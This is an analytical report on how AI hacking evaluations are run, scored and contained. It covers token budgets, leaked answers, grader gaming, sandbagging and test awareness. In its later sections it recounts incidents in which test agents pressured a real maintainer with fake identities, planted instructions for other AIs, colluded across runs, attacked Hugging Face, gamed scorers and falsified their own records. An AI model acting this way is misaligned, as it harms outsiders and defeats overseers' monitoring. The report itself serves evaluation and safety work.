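Each defender's window begins when that defender gets access to the closed model, which may be long after its release or never. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, so a water company abroad could not have used that model to prepare. The window can close early if attackers steal a closed model or get past its safeguards.

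AISI's lag has to be set against the whole time needed for a repair, including finding the flaw, writing a fix, testing it and waiting for a chance to install it. If both clocks start when defenders get the model,

period of exposure = repair time − open-weight lag,

or zero if the repair comes first. Suppose that an office and a plant each need two and a half months to find a flaw and to write and test a fix. The office installs the fix two weeks later, while the plant waits nine months for a scheduled shutdown. The office finishes in three months, before even the shortest estimate of the lag. The plant takes eleven and a half months and is exposed for between four and a half and seven and a half.

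If AI halved the time for everything except the wait, the office would finish in under two months. The plant would also save about five weeks, but it would still be exposed for more than three months. Restricting access to the vulnerable machine could protect the plant sooner, and for some plants that is probably a better use of the time than speeding up the patch.

These repair times are invented, and AISI's comparison does not include real ones, so it is still unclear whether four to seven months is enough for either offices or plants. The useful figure is the share of systems still unrepaired when an equally capable open-weight model comes out. An average repair time would not settle the question, because attackers can look for the systems that owners repair last.

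### What a fair comparison would report

Comparing the gains would require testing attackers and defenders against each other on the same network and measuring harm in one unit, such as hours of lost service. The test would need four conditions: neither side has the model, only the attackers have it, only the defenders have it, and both have it. The model's net effect is the harm when both sides have it minus the harm when neither does.

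Testing attackers and defenders separately cannot show what happens in the fourth condition, where both sides have the model. Suppose that attacks cause 10 hours of lost service when neither side has the model, 30 when only the attackers do and 6 when only the defenders do. Adding the two changes to the original 10 hours predicts 26 hours when both have it. The real figure could be 12 if defending agents were especially good at spotting attacking agents' mistakes, or 40 if the defending agents responded to a surge in suspicious activity by shutting down healthy machines.

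Offices and plants would need separate results. For each, the report would have to give:

- the harm under all four conditions, with margins of error
- the cost of each completed attack and each attack stopped, including people's time
- how many attempts an attacker can afford, and how many systems the defender has to protect
- the disruption that defenders cause themselves, including in runs without an attack
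- which models each side can use and from what date, and which actions need human approval
- the share of systems repaired in each month after defenders get the model

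## What can make a test score misleading?

A single test can both understate and overstate a model's ability. On Zero Energy, the lack of internet access may have made the models look weaker than they are, while the lack of a security team and what Thesis9 calls a head start may have made them look stronger. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so each needs its own estimate.

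### What happens when the budget grows

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how scores change with the token budget on seven benchmarks. Five cover software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The other two are AISI's own cyber tests. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five attempted the cyber range *The Last Ones*, with up to 100 million.

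For each attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, so one set of runs also gives the score at every smaller token budget. An attempt that succeeded after 20 million tokens counts as a failure with a budget of 10 million and a success with a budget of 50 million.

The researchers counted a model as having levelled off if its score rose by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models had levelled off on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on *The Last Ones* were still improving at 100 million. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably because Sonnet was stuck early in the attack and Mythos was already completing most of it.

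Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the token budget above the usual level barely improved scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. Hacking tests are therefore unusually sensitive to the token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

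A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, and that an agent uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work. No model completed *The Last Ones*, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation.

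Larger budgets seem to change the gaps between models' scores more than the models' ranking. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so their lead grows, although AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests on the Splunk questions, for example, four models ranked in the same order whether the spending limit was $0.80 or $2.10 per attempt.

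Unequal budgets can reverse a comparison. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro at both budget limits, but its 74.1% at $0.80 is lower than V4 Pro's 77.8% at $2.10. Anyone who took those two scores from separate reports would wrongly rank V4 Pro higher.

### Why keep a low cap?

AISI has kept its 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress over time, which makes sense because raising the cap can increase a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If testers raised the cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens between two annual reports, the second report would show a success rate six times as high for the same model.

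A score from a test with a low token cap shows only what models can do within that cap. The cap also affects the estimated rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would fall to about 2.9 months.

Testers can avoid the choice by publishing the whole curve, or at least the scores at the old cap and at a much larger one. AISI now tests at several budgets. At 50 million tokens, its runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but a small research group might not be able to.

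### Failures that reveal little about ability

A test can understate a model's ability if it uses a weak agent scaffold or none. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviewed hacking benchmarks and found that, in every one, the gap between a bare model and the same kind of model in an agent scaffold was larger than the gap between successive model generations. A low score from a bare model is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker with ordinary tools could do.

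Scores also depend on whether a model can try again after a wrong answer. Allowing this raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on the five non-cyber benchmarks in the inference study. In AISI's cyber tests, agents learn whether they have succeeded and can continue if they haven't. This is realistic for an attacker, who finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, but it would be less realistic for an analyst writing an incident report, who has nobody to point out that the first version is wrong.

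A test score can understate a model's ability if some tasks have broken scorers, which give every model a zero however good its work. The inference study dropped three of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, because their scorers did not work reliably. If it had counted them as failures, a perfect model would have scored 97%, and readers might have mistaken the missing 3% for a weakness in the model.

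Testers also treat technical faults differently. Kassianik and colleagues reported a success rate of 76.5% on Cybench for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. They counted as failures six attempts in which the connection to the model's provider failed. Without those attempts, the rate would have been about 81%. AISI, by contrast, excluded the interrupted GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy from its count. Counting faults as failures measures the service a customer receives, while excluding them comes closer to measuring the model. Both methods are reasonable, but readers need to know which one the testers used.

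Refusals can lower a score even more, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.4% on Cybench. Kassianik and colleagues detected refusals partly by matching typical phrases of apology or inability, and they ended each attempt at the first refusal they detected. A real user could rephrase the request, so the score may understate what the model would do even with its safeguards on.

### Leaked answers

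CAISI found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag tasks. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but it does not stop models from using solutions they may have memorised in training. *CTFusion* (2026) treats the two problems separately.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) summarises the results of the CTFusion experiments. Agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a reused benchmark and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. The live tasks may have been harder, and human competitors also search the web for techniques, so neither gap is a reliable measure of leakage.

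A larger gap appeared when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on known browser flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Here too, some of the difference may be because the newer flaws are harder.

The 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about. But real attackers can read published solutions too. A model that has memorised how to exploit well-known flaws is dangerous to a plant that still runs software with those flaws, and discounting its score for leakage would understate the danger.

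A score can be misleading if the benchmark itself reveals the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents worked out the correct answers from the benchmark's published code. The investigators did not examine the agents' final submissions, so nobody has established whether this affected any reported score.

Testers can look for leaks by withholding the evidence, as Kassianik and colleagues did with the Splunk logs, or by writing new tasks and keeping them private. However, outsiders cannot check whether private tasks work.

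### Exploited scoring and easy targets

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task, which CAISI calls "grader gaming". In some of its cyber tests, models crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A scorer that checks only whether the server has stopped would count this as a success. That would be a mistake if the score is meant to show skill at finding flaws, but it may be correct if the score is meant to show whether a model could harm a plant that needs the server.

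Fixing such loopholes can lower scores. CVE-Bench tests agents on known flaws in web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang's blog post announcing the benchmark's second version, reports that two corrections stopped agents from cheating and reduced their success rates.

Planted weaknesses, missing defenders and starting access given to the agent cause a different problem. The score may be accurate for the network that the agent attacked, but it becomes misleading when people apply it to a harder one. Suppose a model completes 60% of attacks on an undefended network that it can already reach, while a real attacker has, to use invented figures, a one in five chance of getting in and a one in two chance of avoiding the security team. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time. Readers who see only the 60% in a headline could overestimate the attacker's chance of success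 tenfold.

### Three successes in ten runs

Small samples can produce errors in either direction. A convenient way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten runs, the centre is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 36%, and the margin is about 25 points either way.

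| Result | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 65% to 99% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

Other methods give slightly different limits. The interval of 7% to 65% for Cooling Tower, which also had three successes in ten, comes from a more conservative method. The simplest textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for 12 successes in 12 because it gives a margin of zero, even though a model that succeeds 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

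The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three completions would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version may well be better, as its completion of Cooling Tower suggests, but these 20 runs alone are weak evidence of that.

For a success rate near 30%, it would take around 80 runs to reduce the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way. At $85 per run, 80 runs of *The Last Ones* would cost $6,800. This is probably much less than the cost of designing and building a range, so doing only ten runs to save money seems unwise when the result will inform a decision about releasing a model.

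### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy support an estimated success rate of 76% to 100% for further runs there. They provide much less information about how it would do on other companies' networks, and more runs on Zero Energy would not fix this.

If a model could always break into half of all company networks and never into the other half, 12 runs on one network would give either 12 successes or none. We could not tell from either result that the true rate across companies is 50%. For estimating that rate, the 12 runs count as a single observation, and the Wilson interval for one success in one trial is 21% to 100%.

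Real models are less extreme, but repeated runs of the same combination also tended to end the same way in PLCBench. If testers can do 12 runs, they would learn far more about companies in general by running the agent once on each of 12 different networks. Even then, the networks would have to resemble real ones, and their builders might all make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Who marks the run?

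Most cyber attack tests use a program to check a record that the agent does not write, such as a captured flag or, in PLCBench, the simulator's log of the process. An agent therefore cannot pass by describing its work persuasively. But the program checks only the conditions its designers thought of, so it can count a crashed server as a successful exploit.

A language model can read the whole transcript and detect that an agent copied a published solution. CAISI uses models this way because it has far too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI gives each reviewing model a list of the known kinds of cheating on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else.

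Models make mistakes when they mark test runs. Malacaria and Zhang found that an impressive label raised the rating of a bad plan. Even a low error rate can distort a score when successes are rare. If five of 100 runs succeed, a marker that recognises all five but wrongly passes 5% of the failures will report about ten successes.

A sensible approach is to have a program check whether the outcome occurred and a language model flag suspicious runs. People can then review a random sample of transcripts, including some the model did not flag, to estimate how often the model is wrong.

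### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from AISI, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each came from a test. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

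The study's benchmarks included Cybench, but its transcripts of agents in real use came mostly from coding sessions. It therefore does not show that a model could tell a realistic cyber range from a company's network. Li and colleagues also measured only whether the models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they noticed unprompted or acted differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering models' internal signals of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. It cites another in which adding or removing models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding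 that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at recognising tests without changing its behaviour in response.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. That assessment concerned what the model would choose to do. A model's awareness of being tested is probably a smaller problem for tests of what it can do, because it cannot complete a hard attack merely by realising that it is in an exercise.

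A model might deliberately underperform on a cyber test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and its score would be too low. It might instead attempt an attack because the target is obviously fake, even though it would refuse to attack a real company. The result would then overstate the risk from the deployed model, but not its capability.

Sandbagging is hard to detect because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones is an unreliable sign of it, because the difficulty labels may be poor. That is the more likely explanation for why GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Easy ones. A better check would be to run the same tasks twice, once in an obvious test setting and once in a realistic one. A large difference in success would be a warning, but similar scores would not rule out sandbagging, because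 the model might have recognised both settings as tests.

### What a report needs to state

Many reports leave out the information needed to judge these errors. The inference study examined 61 published sources on how testers had run benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a review of research on hacking agents that found most studies reported little beyond the number of successes.

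A model's score on a benchmark can differ between reports, even when the same company publishes both. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. The company's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives Sol's result as 34 of 226, or 15%. If Irregular had only added 29 challenges and kept the old results, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the new ones, more than half. A change in the setup or in the mix of challenges seems more likely.

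Irregular states clearly that its test of Sol left out the safeguards used in deployment, and that it counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving a challenge at least once in five attempts, so the same ability can appear as 20% or 67% depending on how it is scored.

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

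| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version or checkpoint, its reasoning setting and the dates of the test |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, the type of account, the number of refusals and how they counted |
| Tools | The scaffold, the software and internet access available, and whether the agent could try again after a wrong answer |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and how many runs reached each limit |
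| Starting access | The agent's position on the network, its login details and what it knew about the target, including anything provided by mistake |
| Defenders | Which automatic protections were running, who or what read the alerts, and whether they could respond |
| Number of runs | The attempts per task, the number of different tasks or networks, and how the testers combined the attempts |
| Failures | Where each failed run stopped and why, and which runs the testers excluded |

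For an industrial test, the report should also state which process readings the agent could see, and how far and for how long the process had to deviate before the run counted as a success.

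## How can such tests be run and published without causing harm?

To test a model as an attacker, researchers give it hacking tools and a target, often with its safeguards turned off. In July 2026 AISI lost control of such a test while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs.

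### Ten runs out of 122

In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent messages to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found what it had left and used it.

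| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it. One member of the public opened the malicious code, but was suspicious enough to do so in an isolated environment.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, which testers can't remove by resetting the range between runs. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

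### How it happened

AISI had given the agents open internet access, so none had to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. The agents needed the access to download tools, and AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually does in these tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive work, without the safety classifiers used in its public counterpart, Fable 5. The test conditions may therefore have been closer to invited customers' ordinary use than to the public's.

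In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented all of the misbehaviour. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

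The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own, and nobody noticed the activity until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

Two earlier findings, neither involving an attack on outsiders, had given reason to doubt that agents would stay within the exercise. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from 21 July, four days before the trouble started, reporting that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In an April experiment, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

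A clearer warning about real people might have helped, though probably not reliably. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so testers can't assume that newer models will behave better.

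### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made three changes, with support from the NCSC:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify access for an evaluation, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.
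- **Monitoring.** AISI committed to a system that watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside their scope.
- **Design.** Testers are to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

AISI described this as the first phase and did not resume everything. Later that month, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was still scaling up its work on security, sandboxing and monitoring. It had also begun auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of iTnews's report. When it disclosed the incident, AISI was still agreeing the scope of an outside review by METR.

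The network controls are probably the most important of the three changes, because they can still protect outsiders if the monitoring fails or the model misbehaves. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also says that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived login credentials that testers can quickly revoke. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

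### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cutting off internet access only works if the separation holds in practice. Earlier in July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit specified software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

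Faults in the benchmark had made many of these agents' tasks impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had found each other through an internal service for installing software packages, which did not keep its users' activity separate. AISI had given its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, so both incidents began with something testers had provided for a routine purpose.

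The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own work. They had falsified some records, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. A monitor that relies only on data from the agent's own machine could therefore miss some of the agent's actions. PLCBench avoids this problem by recording network traffic and the physical process outside the agent's sandbox.

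The separation between a test and real systems can fail even when the agent does nothing to break it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

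A simple precaution would be to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every run. AISI has also built SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Even so, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

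### What isolation costs

The case for giving models internet access during tests is that real attackers can use it to download tools, read manuals and look up recently discovered flaws. A model that fails without internet access might succeed with it, and a developer who relied on the failure could release a dangerous model with too little protection. That mistake could harm far more people than a badly contained test.

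An agent with internet access can contact people who have not agreed to take part in the test, and testers can't reliably undo what it does to them. Internet access makes the test conditions more realistic, but it can also make a score less accurate, because agents use it to look up solutions, as CAISI found.

Testers can avoid much of this conflict by putting the resources inside the sandbox. In PLCBench, agents had public software libraries for communicating with industrial controllers, but the network had no path to the internet. Testers could add manuals and saved copies of web pages, but they would have to guess what an agent might need. Saved pages also can't be used to test the part of an attack that involves deceiving people.

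Simulated people could fill the gap, but if testers tell an agent that everyone it meets is simulated and the isolation then fails, the agent has a reason to treat real people as simulated too. It would be safer to tell the agent which systems are in scope and that anything else it reaches may be real. This would avoid misleading the agent, although Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that the warning would not always restrain it.

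Isolation mainly makes failures harder to interpret. Both Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access, and that success would be no more convincing if they had been online. It therefore makes sense to test offline first, and to consider limited access only if the model fails and an important decision depends on why. Testers could then repeat the same tasks with a person approving each new site. If the success rate rose from 50% to 52%, isolation would have cost little. If it rose from 30% to 60%, the offline score would have been a poor guide to a real attacker's chances. (These percentages are invented.)

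### Equipment that cannot be reset

Testers can restore every machine on a simulated office network from a saved copy. Tests on industrial equipment can burst a pipe or injure a worker, and that harm can't be reversed in the same way. The equipment can also break without a successful attack, as the accidents with routine scans showed.

There is also less time to intervene. AISI needed up to an hour to stop its runs after the alert, while the average PLCBench run lasted about half an hour. In a plant, a response that slow could come after the damage. Monitoring would have to block a dangerous command before it reached the equipment, and a physical safeguard such as a relief valve would have to work even if monitoring failed.

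Zhou and colleagues used their own controllers on an isolated network with no connection to production systems. They simulated the process to avoid damaging equipment.

These precautions, along with the ban on reprogramming controllers, limit what the test can show. It can't show whether an agent would have wrecked a controller by reprogramming it, and a simulated tank can fail only in ways its equations describe. Testing on a working plant would remove these limits, but probably no result would justify the risk to the people who work there or depend on it. A small water-pumping rig with mechanical safety devices and nobody nearby could show some real physical effects at much lower risk.

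### What to publish

A test that is safe to run can still cause harm if its results help attackers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs could make an attack easier to assemble, and they set out in advance what they will release and withhold.

| Material | Why researchers want it | How it could help an attacker | PLCBench's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of each run | To recalculate the scores | Shows which models do best | Release |
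| Scoring rules and process models | To check the marking and reuse the test | Gives a place to practise | Release |
| Prompts and tool descriptions | To repeat the runs | Saves some preparation | Release with sensitive details removed |
| Timelines of runs | To see where agents failed | Shows a possible route | Release redacted examples |
| Attack scripts and exact successful commands | To confirm that the attacks worked | Could be reused directly | Withhold |

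This seems a sensible limit on what to publish, because the withheld material is the most useful to an attacker and most researchers can do without it. But withholding it restricts what outsiders can check. They will be able to recalculate the published success rates from the records and rerun the version with a software controller. That version has one common interface, so it can't be used to test the finding that unfamiliar controllers stopped many of the agents. Another laboratory would have to buy and set up its own controllers to check that finding.

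Frenos, by contrast, withheld the names of the models it tested, which makes its results much less useful to other researchers. This probably does little to hinder an attacker, who can try several models cheaply, and PLCBench's results already show a clear leader. The case for withholding a name is stronger when an open-weight model does unexpectedly well, because its developer cannot recall it or add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can act on a private warning, so a short delay before publishing the name would usually be enough.

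Independent reviewers can check some of what the public cannot see. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with Wijk and colleagues but could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A reviewer could similarly check Frenos's model names or a sample of PLCBench's successful runs. But large reviews are expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of free API credits, and they still had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents.

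Withholding attack scripts may also become less effective. AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can re-create attack software from a detailed description, that description could be nearly as useful to an attacker as the code.

### Keeping the answers out of training data

Publication can also spoil a benchmark for later models, which may learn the answers in training. Agents can also use a published description during the test. Within hours, the ExploitGym agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they did not simply submit it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

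PLCBench is less vulnerable to this kind of cheating because there is no secret text to submit. An agent that knows the rule for success still has to bring the process to the required state and hold it there. But a future model could have learned a lot about these four processes from the released files, and a high score might then be weak evidence of how it would handle a different process.

Complete records of successful attacks are the worst thing to publish on both counts, since people could reuse them and models could learn from them. Tasks can carry one of these risks without the other. For example, a question about an industrial standard is harmless to publish, but it stops being a good test once models have memorised the answer. Scoring rules usually carry less risk of either kind, provided the score depends on a result that the agent has to produce.

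Testers could publish their rules and a few sample tasks, and keep the rest private until they have replacements. PLCBench's design would make replacing tasks fairly easy, because researchers can swap in new controllers and processes without changing the scoring system. Before testing begins, testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each private task, a short code that changes if anyone alters the task. When they retire the tasks and release those that are safe to share, outsiders could use the fingerprints to confirm that these were the ones the models had attempted.

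## Do test results predict real attacks, and when should they trigger action?

By December 2026, two models had taken over AISI's hardened network without help. If such tests predict real attacks, the incidents that victims and security agencies report should eventually change. Some official statements from autumn 2026 describe such a change, while others seem to deny it.

### What the official statements count

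In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since then, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system in a single month, but that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported that the NCSC had found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

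All of these statements can be true, because they count different things.

| Statement | What it counts | What could change the count while harm stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Record patching since June | Flaws that software makers fixed | Developers search harder for flaws |
| No matching rise in exploitation | Known attacks that use software flaws | Attackers get better at hiding |
| Marked rise since September | Attacks in which somebody recognised the use of AI | Attackers switch tools, or investigators learn to recognise AI |

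If there are 1,000 attacks a month and the share that use AI rises from 5% to 20%, the number of AI-assisted attacks quadruples but the total stays the same. Because these attackers relied on old weaknesses, the number of newly discovered flaws was also unlikely to track their attacks closely.

The NCSC's category also mixes different outcomes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the incidents involved automated attempts on services exposed to the internet. Some caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

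The NCSC's annual figures do not show how much attacks have risen, because they end on 31 August, just before the reported rise. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives 1,831 reports of attacks over the year, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* counts only attacks by hostile states on critical infrastructure. These averaged 40 a month, while the NCSC supported an average of 28 incidents of all kinds a month. The 200 attacks therefore probably include many that did not need the agency's help.

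### How far attacks on industry have got

For industrial operators, it matters whether an attacker only tried to get in, reached the office network, reached the operational technology (OT) or disrupted the physical process. Published accounts differ in how far the attackers got and in how strong the evidence is that the attackers used AI.

| Case | What happened | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
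| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Intrusions aimed at about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers | Strong: agents did much of the work |
| Water utility described by Dragos | An intruder inside the network took an interest in a server linked to industrial systems | Strong: the intruder used Claude |
| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Mainly reconnaissance and testing | Strong: US agencies identified AI-generated scripts |
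| US water systems, summer 2026 | Changes in water pressure in some towns | Indirect |
| UK power plant, reported in August 2026 | A four-day shutdown | None described |
| Poland's energy grid, December 2025 | An attack that failed to cause the outage it could have | None described |

Evidence that attackers used AI is weaker for attacks that caused physical disruption than for those where none has been established. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, relays Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude with little human involvement. Spies want documents, and a chemical company keeps most of those on its office network, so the campaign provides little evidence about attacks on plants.

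The controller campaign targeted OT directly. Five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts for "reconnaissance and capability development". Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes them calling the campaign an "active threat" that could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, points out that the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

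The water attacks come closest to connecting AI with a physical effect. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the AI-generated scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in those attacks. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. This links AI to the type of equipment attacked, but does not show that AI caused any town's loss of control.

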